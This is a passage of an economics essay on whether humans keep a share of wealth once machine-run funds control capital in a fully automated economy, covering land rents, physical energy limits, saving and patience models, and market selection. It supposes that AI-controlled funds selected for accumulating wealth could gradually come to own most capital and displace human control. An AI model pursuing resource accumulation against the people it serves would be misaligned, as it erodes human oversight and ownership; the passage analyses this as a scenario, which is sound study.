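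In the Cobb-Douglas case, humans would get 5% of income forever, though total income would be enormous. Trammell similarly argues that even if poor countries owned all of the world's natural resources, it would probably be a long time before they received more than 5% of world income. So owning land protects the human share well only if limits bind, and the evidence from the past fifty years doesn't suggest that they soon will.

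The human share of wealth, h, depends on land prices as well as rents. In the earlier example, the gross return starts at 40% and capital loses 10% of its value a year. If the elasticity is one half, and machines reinvest everything until the net return falls to 5% and then spend what they earn, land ends up with 42% of gross income. It makes up 68% of all wealth, because land doesn't wear out and its owners can keep the whole rent. If humans own and control all the land, h is 68%.

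Whether that is a gain depends on what investors expected. If they had originally valued land as though rents would never rise, humans would have started with about 7% of wealth. If they had foreseen everything that would happen, they would have bid up the price of land at once, and humans would have started with 77%. The human share would then have fallen to 68%, because humans spent their rent while machines reinvested. Resource limits raise the human share of wealth only to the extent that land prices don't already reflect them.

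This makes it dangerous for people to sell land early. If a machine-run fund forecast rents better than people did, it could buy land before prices rose and keep the gains. Even a seller who got a fair price would lose her share of resources if she spent the money. After enough sales, the same scarcity would hurt humans, because they would be paying machines rent for farmland and homes.

People may also own land that gains little value from automation. Trammell notes that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly in their own homes. A house usually gets its value from the building and from being near other people, and he expects both to matter less in an automated economy. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Pasture might become much more valuable if solar farms and robot factories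 needed the space, but a small plot in Kansas City might not. People also don't necessarily own the resources of the country they live in. Trammell cites Piketty's figure that foreigners own about half of South Africa's.

Machines could avoid paying rent to humans by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Trammell mentions international waters and outer space as places where capital might operate outside any country's jurisdiction. Suppose machines in the example claimed nine units of the resource for every unit that humans owned. Once capital had grown twenty-fold, resources would earn only about 10% of all income, because they would be less scarce. Humans would collect a tenth of that, or about 1% of all income instead of 51%.

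### The British landowners

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the British economist David Ricardo argued that economic growth would enrich landowners at the expense of everyone who invested in anything else. His example has three grades of land, which yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same labour and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent for it. When a growing population forces farmers onto the second grade, owners of the best land can charge 10 quarters in rent. When farmers need the third grade, the rent on the best land rises to 20 quarters and the second grade starts to earn 10.

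Because food gets harder to produce, money wages have to rise just to feed the workers, and profits shrink until further investment is no longer worthwhile. Something similar happens in the invented economy with an elasticity of one half, where rents rise and the return falls until accumulation stops. Ricardo knew that better farming and imported grain could delay this, and he opposed the Corn Laws, which restricted imports.

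British industry grew for two centuries without running out of land. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland was worth about four years of national income in the early eighteenth century, well over half of all British wealth. Today it is worth less than a tenth of a year's income and under 2% of wealth. Much of the fall happened because other wealth grew, such as houses, factories and financial assets. But rents also fell outright in the late nineteenth century, when railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies.

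British landlords faced both substitutes for their land and competition from new land. Coal substituted for land by replacing firewood and the horses that had needed pasture. The prairies were new land that British landlords didn't own, and after Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, the landlords couldn't keep the grain out. Landowners who had coal under their fields or land in a growing city did much better than those who had only wheat.

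The comparison is weaker for an economy that has already claimed all the land and sunlight within reach, because Britain could import food from land not yet in use. Ricardo's mechanism might therefore work eventually, after a long delay. Machine-controlled wealth could grow many times over during that delay, leaving people who had kept only their land with a small share of the total by the time land became scarce.

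## How much growth physics allows

Physics partly determines how much machine-controlled wealth could grow before land and energy ran short. Machines need energy, and nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), puts present human energy use at 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts. A limit n times as high would allow energy use to double log₂ n times.

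### Heat, sunlight and the Sun

Energy use of 18 TW, spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, comes to about 0.035 watts per square metre. A hundredfold increase would bring it to 3.5 watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment put the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 3.9 watts per square metre, and the eventual warming at about 3°C. So a hundredfold rise in energy use, which takes 6.6 doublings, would warm the planet about as much as doubling carbon dioxide would.

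This applies to fusion, fission, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space, which all add heat. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so it adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers.

Energy use could physically keep rising. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which a runaway greenhouse begins once the Earth receives 10% to 21% more sunlight. Water vapour then traps so much heat that the oceans eventually evaporate. If waste heat has the same effect as sunlight, the runaway greenhouse would begin three or four doublings after energy use has grown a hundredfold.

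Heat would seriously endanger people before it endangered machines, since chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person. Each firm would also get the full benefit of the energy it used while sharing the heat with everyone else. So a heat limit low enough to protect people would hold only if someone enforced it.

The next limit is sunlight. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 TW of it (1,360 watts per square metre over a disc of 127 million square kilometres), which is 9,600 times present energy use, or 13.2 doublings away. Solar panels could capture only part of this, because clouds and ice reflect some sunlight, oceans cover most of the planet and panels are inefficient. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 8.4 doublings away, but would leave no land for farming.

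The Sun's whole output is far larger, at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 21 trillion times present use. At the Earth's distance of 150 million kilometres, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,360 watts, and a sphere of that radius has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. Machines would have to surround the Sun with solar collectors to use its whole output.

| Ceiling | Times present use | Doublings | Doubling monthly | Doubling yearly | Doubling every 20 years |
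|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating like doubled carbon dioxide | 100 | 6.6 | 7 months | 7 years | 133 years |
| Solar panels on all land | 330 | 8.4 | 8 months | 8 years | 168 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,600 | 13.2 | 13 months | 13 years | 265 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 21 trillion | 44.3 | 3.7 years | 44 years | 885 years |

The world economy has recently doubled about every 20 years, and the earlier estimates have a fully automated economy doubling about every year. At the 2.3% annual growth rate Murphy uses, energy use would double every 30 years, passing all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in just over 400 years and the Sun's total output in 1,300. Even if energy use grew only 1% a year, waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024).

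Errors in the starting figure barely change how far away the ceilings are. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* estimates that people release about 23 TW of heat. Starting from that figure would bring every ceiling closer by only a third of a doubling.

The human share can fall a long way before growth reaches these ceilings. In the earlier example, humans start with 90% of all wealth and reinvest half their returns, while machines reinvest everything. If wealth grows in proportion to energy use, the human share is about 25% after energy use rises a hundredfold. It is about 3% when the economy uses as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and less than a millionth when it uses the Sun's whole output. With faster growth, the economy reaches each of these levels sooner, but the human share at each level is the same.

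### Getting more from each unit of energy

Output can grow faster than energy use. Abbot and Malani find that between 1965 and 2020 the world's energy use grew by about 2.1% a year, while output per unit of energy grew by 1.2%. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, the economy could grow by 1.2% a year without using any more energy. If population stayed constant and income per person kept rising at the same rate as before, energy use would grow by only about 0.5% a year, and the runaway greenhouse would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away instead of about 300.

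When the model also includes where new technology comes from, waste heat either limits growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on assumptions that all seem plausible. A shrinking population can delay the limit by using less energy, and a fast-growing one can do so by producing more inventors. Full automation would make a delay from a shrinking population less likely, since investors could add machine workers as quickly as they could build them. Growth in the number of workers might still delay the limit if many of those machines did research.

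Efficiency can't improve forever, though. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy. Murphy expects well under a tenfold improvement in most uses of energy, or at most 3.3 doublings.

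Computing has much more room to grow. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is about three million times its figure of roughly 10¹³ for current chips, a gap of 21 to 22 doublings.

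Present chip designs could improve perhaps 200-fold, which would close only a small part of that gap. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, but no one has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Better software might add another trillion-fold gain in what machines learn from the same amount of computing. That figure is the midpoint of a range from a billion to a quadrillion, given in a research note that Forethought itself calls rough.

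A three-million-fold gain in computing efficiency wouldn't multiply economic output by three million. If a tenth of an economy's energy went into computing, perfectly efficient chips would free only that tenth for making steel or moving goods. The economy could instead keep using that energy to do vastly more computing, but the saturation that Kording and Marinescu describe would limit the benefit.

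Physics also limits computing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation of the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. An ordinary computer is forty orders of magnitude below that limit, and would reach it in about 250 years if computing power kept doubling every two years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimated that no civilisation could sustain the historical pace of growth in computing power for more than 600 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light.

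### Whether value can grow without matter

Murphy argues that output must eventually level off if energy and materials do. Suppose physical goods make up half the economy when their supply stops growing, and the whole economy keeps growing tenfold each century. Their share would fall to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would become almost free, and Murphy points out that one person could then buy the whole supply and raise the price.

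This is a good argument against food becoming free, but it doesn't show that growth must stop. Physical goods could keep half of all spending if their prices rose relative to everything else. If the quantity of other goods then grew by 4% a year, total output would still grow by about 2%. So the harder question is whether the other half of the economy could keep improving forever.

Hanson argued that present growth rates cannot last another ten thousand years, because people will eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and the speed of light limits how fast they can reach more atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He asked why everyone couldn't rule a simulated utopia if people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones.

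Hanson replied, in a passage the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, that the world economy doubles about every 15 years and at that rate would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Caplan answered in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009) by imagining a universe with one person and one very good virtual reality machine. Whatever this person thinks of happens, so Caplan saw no reason not to call the person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

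Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, makes a version of Hanson's argument that assumes slower growth. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would multiply the economy by 3 × 10⁷⁰, so each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky answers objections like Caplan's by asking what such a number would mean. He imagines a single experience worth 10⁷¹ times everything the world now produces in a year. A person who didn't mind risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. He then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person, and that every second of each person's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach even that level in about 9,150 years.

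Karnofsky acknowledges that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but he seems right that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects a trend a few centuries old to last another hundred centuries. Caplan's example also assumes that a person can enjoy unlimited improvement, which is the point in dispute.

Some readers of *This Can't Go On* asked why they should care about a limit thousands of years away. Faster growth would bring it much closer. Karnofsky calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years, before reaching such limits.

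The dispute matters less for ownership than it might seem, because even a simulated utopia runs on computers. People who own neither the computers nor the energy that powers them depend on the owners.

### Beyond the solar system

A reader of Caplan's first post pointed out that moving to other stars would help only a little, because the mass within reach grows with the cube of time. If machines spread outwards in all directions at a constant speed v, they have reached a sphere of radius vt after t years. When matter is spread evenly, the resources in that sphere are

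R = (4/3)πDv³t³,

where D is the quantity of resources per unit of volume. The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the total:

(dR/dt)/R = 3/t.

Faster ships reach more resources by any given date, but their speed doesn't change the growth rate. After a hundred years, resources grow 3% a year whether the ships travel at the speed of light or a hundredth of it. The rate falls below 2% after 150 years, to 0.3% after a thousand and to 0.03% after ten thousand. Each doubling increases the total time elapsed by 26%, so resources that doubled between years 1,000 and 1,260 would not double again until year 1,587.

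The formula assumes that machines can use resources as soon as they reach them, which is generous. It also overstates later growth within our galaxy, which is a fairly thin disc. Once the expansion reached the top and bottom of the disc, resources would grow more like the square of time, at a rate of 2/t.

Exponential growth would have to end soon after an economy had used up the Sun's output. The nearest other star is a little over four light-years away, so an economy that kept doubling every year would need the output of about 19 Suns by the time a ship travelling at the speed of light could get there. Murphy puts the number of stars in the galaxy at 100 billion, enough for about 37 more doublings, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Over that period, growth would average one doubling every 2,700 years.

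Slow growth in resources wouldn't stop ownership from changing, since people who spent more than they earned could still sell what they had to machines that saved.

### The limits that bind first

An automated economy would reach other limits well before any of these. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares those nearer limits by payback time, the time a sector takes to produce enough to replace its own capital and everything used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than 10% per day, even if panels were all it had to build.

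With present technology, electric power tightly limits growth. In the calculations for a fully automated American economy, a power sector built from today's solar farms has a payback time of 1.6 years. The whole economy could then grow at a continuous rate of at most 0.48 a year, which would double it every 17 months. With the present mix of fuels, it could double every seven months, but carbon emissions would become enormous long before the fuel ran out.

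Better engineering could remove most of this constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25, which need far less material. Such a system, including storage and a thousand kilometres of transmission lines, would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. When factories, construction and transport are also counted, solar power could double every ten days to a month. The design is theoretical and relies on perovskite tandem cells, which no one yet makes on a large scale. Even so, the power shortage looks temporary, though it could last years, or decades if the engineering proves difficult.

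It is harder to judge how much chips will limit growth. The same calculations give computing a payback time of only ten days, a third of the figure for electric power with the present fuel mix. But that figure values a data centre's output by the wages it saves, and is little guide to how quickly anyone could build the factories that make the most advanced chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that chips and robots need long supply chains and might hold growth back more than energy does. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their power use could rise a hundredfold before reaching 10 to 30% of that supply. A shortage of chip factories would also be a temporary limit, because people and machines can build more of them.

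Construction time limits how fast an economy can grow, but not how large it can become. Even very good robots could not eliminate it entirely, because materials need time to travel and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. In the solar design, though, the doubling time is still about a month or less even with a twelve-day delay at every step of the supply chain.

Minerals are partly a permanent limit. To supply 100 TW, the solar design would need more iodine and caesium than the world's known reserves, the deposits that miners can profitably extract now. At 1,000 TW, it would need about twice the world's tin reserves. Covering all land with panels would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, but known resources, which include deposits too expensive to mine today, contain only 1.5 billion. Machines could extract iodine from seawater, design cells without caesium and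 recycle old panels, so the first shortages would probably raise costs and slow construction without ending growth. But the Earth's crust contains a fixed amount of copper, so a large enough economy would eventually have to use something else.

During a shortage, the owners of existing power plants, chip factories and mines would earn unusually high returns. Almost all of these owners would be human at first, so the shortage would raise the human share of resources if they reinvested the extra income. But their advantage in power and chips would disappear as investors built more power plants and chip factories.

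## How differences in saving change who owns capital

Extra income earned during a shortage raises an owner's share of capital only if she saves it, and the same is true of ordinary returns. Suppose that property is secure, no wealth passes from human to machine control, nobody earns wages and both sides earn the same return. The difference between the growth rates of human and machine wealth then equals the difference between the rates at which the two sides spend their wealth. If humans spend 4% of their wealth each year and machine-controlled funds spend 1%, the ratio of human to machine wealth shrinks by 3% a year, and the human share falls from 90% to 50% in 73 years.

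### Why patient investors do not already own everything

In Christiano's model of capital accumulation, this process continues until extremely patient owners hold the great majority of resources. Their shares then stay fixed unless some of them lose patience. History has not followed this pattern. Christiano notes that savings rates are nowhere near 100%, and he thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had only a small and unpredictable effect on today's world.

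Most of the obstacles he blames, such as taxes and heirs with different values, shrink a fortune the way extra spending does. Suppose a family fortune earns 5% a year, the family spends 1% of it each year, and taxes take another 1.5%. Every 30 years the heirs squander a third of what they inherit, which averages about 1.4% a year. The fortune then grows by just over 1% a year, more slowly than the world economy.

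Christiano expects machine intelligence to weaken these obstacles, but it might not do so equally for humans and machines. A machine-run fund can last indefinitely without passing to heirs, while a human family with excellent machine managers still has children who may want to spend the money. In this example, the heirs' squandering alone would cut the human share from 90% to 50% in about 160 years.

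Owners also lose part of the value they create to others who happen to benefit from it. Christiano argues that this wouldn't spread wealth in a machine economy, because the beneficiaries would mostly be machines too. Someone who owned 1% of the machines would collect 1% of those gains.

### The most patient owner

In 1928 the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey ended a paper on saving with the conjecture that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." Becker (1980) proved a version of this conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

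A household's impatience, θ, is the yearly rate at which it discounts future satisfaction. If the return on capital is above θ, the household gains by saving now and consuming more later. If the return is below θ, it prefers to consume some of its capital. When capital has diminishing returns, saving by patient households lowers the return until it equals the θ of the most patient household. Everyone else is too impatient to hold capital at that return. If θ is 2% for the most patient household and 4% for the others, the return settles at 2%, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others consume exactly their wages.

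Becker assumed that households can't borrow. Truman Bewley showed at about the same time that if households can borrow, all but the most patient eventually consume nothing, presumably because they have pledged their future wages to creditors. Full automation would have a similar effect even if nobody borrowed, since people would earn little in wages.

Becker's proof covers an economy that has already settled down. Mitra and Sorger prove in *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013) that if time is continuous, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, wherever the economy starts. Economists have constructed counterexamples in which time moves in separate steps. In some, capital moves in cycles or chaotically, and in one, the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. These counterexamples show that the theorem depends on technical details, but they don't give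 impatient owners a dependable way to keep their wealth.

The theorem also requires diminishing returns. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that if the return is constant, as in the AK model, households whose patience exceeds a threshold set by that return grow richer without limit, while the wealth of less patient households dwindles. At a return of 40%, nearly everyone would be above the threshold, and most people would get richer every year while losing share to more patient people.

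Impatience is only one reason to save less. In the standard model of saving, a household that lives entirely off a constant return has wealth that grows at the rate

(r − θ)/η,

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When η is one, utility is logarithmic, and the household spends exactly θ of its wealth each year whatever the return. A higher η means that the household satiates faster and has less reason to postpone consumption.

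Suppose humans and machines both have an impatience of 2%, but η is two for humans and one for machines. At a return of 20%, human wealth grows by 9% a year and machine wealth by 18%. At 3%, they grow by 0.5% and 1%, and at 2% neither grows. So if humans fall behind because they satiate faster, low returns nearly stop the decline in their share of wealth. But if η is one for both and humans fall behind because they are more impatient, their share declines as fast at low returns as at high ones.

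Trammell makes the argument about satiation in Patel's podcast interview *What remains scarce after AGI?*. He argues that someone who always wants more capital, perhaps to explore the universe, will save more than someone who soon has enough, and will end up with most of the wealth. The economist Alex Imas, the other guest, replies that the rich would consume more if returns fell. Both claims fit the formula, because a lower return reduces everyone's saving, especially among those who were saving the most.

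Impatient households can keep some capital if newcomers continually enter the economy. In Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, newcomers start with no capital, and in the long run either the most patient own everything, as Ramsey expected, or less patient people also hold capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy to the second outcome. The result is less reassuring after full automation, because newcomers with no capital and no wages would have nothing to save.

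Patience might also depend on wealth. If owners became less patient as they grew richer, the richest owners' capital would grow more slowly and others could keep up. Some human heirs behave this way, but nobody knows whether machines would.

### Better forecasts and bolder bets

Machines could also gain a larger share of wealth by predicting better than people. Economists since Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman in the 1950s have argued that markets move wealth towards those who invest well, a process known as market selection. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among investors who are equally patient and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out the rest.

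Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to investors who differ in patience. They assume complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. An investor's survival then depends only on her patience and the accuracy of her beliefs. In the simplest case, where the same kind of event recurs with fixed odds, each investor has a survival index

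−θ − Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the true probability of each outcome and q the probability she believes. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, an investor who thinks it is fair has an error term of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. If the economy depends on one flip a year, her mistake hurts her as much in the long run as being two percentage points more impatient. Patience can therefore make up for bad forecasts. Humans who predicted this badly could still survive against machines that predicted perfectly if the machines were at least two points more impatient.

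Real markets are incomplete, and Blume and Easley show that accurate investors can lose in such markets. Suppose optimists overestimate what an asset will pay and bid up its price. An accurate investor sees that saving will earn her little, so she consumes more now. The optimists keep saving and end up with the wealth.

People could also avoid much of the damage from bad forecasts by not betting on them. Someone who owns a small piece of every asset earns the average return without predicting anything, so she keeps her share if she saves as much as everyone else. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the theory to investors whose beliefs depend partly on a market consensus. Forecasting also costs money, and in one model in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, *Market Competition and Selection*, uninformed investors survive alongside those who pay for information.

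But small investors may not be able to buy a piece of everything. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently, and most small investors can't buy shares in them. He expects the rise to continue because outsiders find it hard to value firms whose main asset is secret technology, though AI might make this easier.

Even investors with the same beliefs can grow at different rates if they take different risks. Suppose a fund can repeatedly bet at even money that the same coin will land heads. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time, its average growth rate per flip is

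0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

Long-run growth is highest when f, the share of wealth staked on each flip, is 20%. Wealth then grows by about 2% per flip. Staking this share follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A fund that stakes 10% grows by 1.5% per flip, while one that stakes 40% shrinks slightly in the long run, even though every bet is in its favour. Staking everything maximises expected wealth but leaves only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten flips.

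Trammell argues that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth, will almost certainly end up with nearly everything. He doubts that investing talent will matter in the long run, since people with the same budget will be able to buy the same machine advice. But owners would still choose how much risk to accept, and people who live off their wealth have good reason to be cautious.

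Blume and Easley's theorem seems to contradict this, because attitudes to risk don't affect survival in it. One difference is that their investors choose how much to save, so a cautious investor can make up for a safer portfolio by saving more. The theorem also applies to economies whose total output is bounded. Attitudes to risk could matter a great deal while an automated economy is growing quickly, and much less after it has reached its limits.

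### What falling returns do to owners who spend

Land and energy limits could lower the return on capital, and the effect on the human share depends on how people decide what to spend. Suppose a woman and a machine-run fund each start with $1 million, and the fund reinvests everything. The table gives her wealth after 25 years as a percentage of the fund's.

| Return | She spends 4% of her wealth | She spends half her income | She spends $40,000 a year |
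|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 8% | 80% |
| 5% | 37% | 54% | 43% |
| 1% | 37% | 88% | 12% |

If she spends a fixed fraction of her wealth, the return doesn't affect her share, because it cancels out as in the share equation. But at a return of 1%, she also gets poorer in absolute terms.

If she spends a fixed fraction of her income, low returns slow the erosion but need not stop it. Resources within reach of machines that spread through space in all directions grow at a rate of 3/t after t years. If wealth grows in proportion, and machines own most of it and reinvest everything, the return on capital is also about 3/t. When humans save a fraction s of their income, their wealth grows at 3s/t, so

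H/M is proportional to t^(−3(1 − s)).

With s at one half, the ratio falls 32-fold between years 100 and 1,000, and another 32-fold by year 10,000. If humans had 10% of all wealth in year 100, they would have about 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.01% in year 10,000. With a constant return of 3%, the ratio would instead fall more than 700,000-fold between years 100 and 1,000.

Fixed living costs have the opposite effect. A budget of $40,000 a year requires $200,000 of capital at a return of 20%, but $4 million at 1%. At 20%, the wealth of the woman with $1 million soon outgrows her expenses, so she never falls below 80% of the fund's wealth. At 1%, she has to sell capital every year and runs out after 29 years. Even at 20%, somebody who starts with $150,000 runs out in seven years.

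So an early period of high returns would help people who had enough capital to live on when it began. If the woman earned 20% for 20 years before the return fell to 1%, she would have about $44 million and could easily live on the income. People who started with too little or arrived too late would be in trouble.

A low return also affects owners differently depending on what they own. If machines become cheap and plentiful, each one earns less and its owner's income falls. But the return on land can fall just because its price rises. A field that earns $40,000 in rent supports its owner equally well whether it sells for $200,000 or $4 million. The low return doesn't force her to sell, though the higher price might tempt her to.

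The hopeful case, in which people always save the same fraction of their income, is the hardest to defend. According to *Is Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism Fundamental?*, both the textbook growth model and the theory of optimal saving imply that net saving falls to zero as growth does. Both theories fit American saving data reasonably well, while a constant net saving rate does not. A household with logarithmic utility and an impatience of 4% saves 80% of its income when the return is 20%, saves nothing when it is 4%, and spends four times its income when it is 1%. The American data come from a human economy with moderate growth, so they can't show how people would behave at returns of 20%, let alone how machines would.

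In an economy that has stopped growing, machines can add to their wealth only by buying what humans sell. Suppose both have logarithmic utility, so each spends a share of its wealth every year equal to its impatience, which is 3% for humans and 1% for machines. Total wealth is constant, so spending must equal income, and when each side owns half, the return is 2%. Human wealth then shrinks by 1% a year, while machine wealth grows by 1%. As machines buy more, the return falls towards their impatience of 1%, which is Becker's outcome. The human share falls from 50% to 10% in about 110 years, as it would in a fast-growing economy with the same gap in impatience.

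### Which people would keep their wealth

Trammell's essay with Patel is mainly about inequality among humans. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, runs from zero, when everyone has the same amount, to one, when a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth. If income came only from capital, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell thinks the Gini for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

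Wealth inequality could keep rising because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Thomas Piketty on Why the World Keeps Getting More Equal*, the economist Thomas Piketty says that the largest American university endowments earned 7 to 9% a year after inflation and expenses from 1980 to 2010, while very small ones earned 2 to 3%. Larger funds can afford better managers and have access to more investments. If large machine-controlled funds earned five percentage points more a year than small human savers, the human share of wealth would shrink as fast as if humans spent five percentage points more of their wealth each year than machines did.

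At present, several things stop fortunes from diverging indefinitely. When the rich accumulate capital, wages rise and returns on capital fall. Young people can earn a living while they have no capital, and founders of new firms overtake old families. Trammell argues that full automation would end all of this, since even the entrepreneurs would be capital that someone owned. In this view, a family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back.

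He concludes that the earth will belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly according to the Kelly criterion, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Having many children wouldn't help a family, because each child would inherit a smaller share of the fortune.

Inequality among people could keep the human share of wealth from falling to zero, though most people would own almost none of what remained. Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth, and the owners of 1% of that human wealth are patient and spend as little as machines do. The other humans spend more, so their share gradually shrinks toward zero. The patient humans start with 0.9% of all wealth and the machines with 10%, and both grow at the same rate, so the human share eventually settles at 0.9/10.9, or about 8%. If the patient humans had started with a tenth of human wealth, it would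 settle at about 47%. The long-run human share therefore depends less on how much the average person saves than on whether anyone saves as much as the machines.

Trammell advises anyone who wants a large share of the future to start accumulating capital early. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models an economy in which everyone tries this. When transformative AI arrives, machines take over all work, and each household receives machine workers in proportion to its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to save beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. But because they all save more, no household increases its share of wealth, and everyone consumes less. Maresca assumes that households share the AI forecasts of people who follow the field closely, and acknowledges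 that most households probably don't.

Extra saving of this kind wouldn't cancel out against machines in the same way, because machines own nothing before they arrive. It would make humans richer at the start, but it would only delay the decline if humans went back to spending more than machines afterwards.

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi complains that economists often leave key assumptions unstated when they describe AI futures. One relevant assumption is that the most patient investors will be human.

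### Whether machines would save more

Patel suggests in the interview that selection will favour AIs, or firms that use them, whose preferences lead them to accumulate wealth. An AI that liked paying human baristas would probably grow more slowly than one that always wanted more computing power. The argument holds even if most machines don't want wealth, provided that some do, that they can own or control capital, and that they keep these preferences as they grow.

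Selection could take a long time, however. If one machine-controlled dollar in a million belonged to funds that reinvested everything, and those funds grew two percentage points a year faster than other machine funds, they would need about 690 years to match the rest. With a ten-point advantage, they would need about 138. Alchian observed that competition rewards whoever does best among those competing, even if they all do poorly. Competition therefore can't favor funds that reinvest everything unless some exist.

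Machines have no biological need to consume, but they may still need to spend to achieve their goals. A fund that exists to cure diseases might spend its money while people are ill rather than keep investing it. A machine whose goal is to run as many simulations as possible must eventually use some computers for simulations instead of for designing or building more computers. Using resources directly for a goal counts as spending, even when it looks like investment in a data centre. A machine that gave equal weight to all future times might invest for centuries before spending anything, but one with a deadline would spend sooner.

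Human owners would also set many of these goals. Someone who buys a machine-run pension fund, for example, wants it to pay a pension. The typical machine fund probably wouldn't start out as a pure saver, though the few that did could eventually matter most.

Market selection might also work against firms that pay their owners well. Blume and Easley's survey describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) that a firm maximising the expected value of its dividends will eventually go bankrupt, because it pays out everything above a fixed reserve and a long enough run of losses will use that reserve up. Firms that keep more of their earnings are more likely to survive, even though they serve their owners worse. A machine manager that kept more of its firm's profits might therefore outlast one that paid them to shareholders.

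Humans can also change their saving habits. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg holds most of his wealth in Meta shares and would rather have the company build data centres than pay him dividends to spend. Several of the richest people already save nearly everything, but getting their heirs to do the same is harder.

Families usually use trusts to leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. An older device, the fee tail, required land to pass down a family and prevented the current holder from selling it, but most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. Trammell expects people to invest more in such arrangements after automation because a single spendthrift generation could ruin a family permanently. He also notes that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a fixed policy than to commit a person to one. That could help human families with AI trustees,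 but it would help AI-controlled funds just as much.

Charitable foundations can also save for a long time. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell thinks this would hardly matter while returns were many times higher. If limits on land and energy later brought the return down to 3%, the rule would shrink a foundation by 2% a year, while machine-controlled funds not subject to it could keep growing.

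A trust protects wealth by taking decisions away from the people it benefits. If the founder is dead and a machine trustee has discretion over how to interpret the instructions, the family's fortune no longer counts towards the human share.

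## Capital that machines run without human supervision

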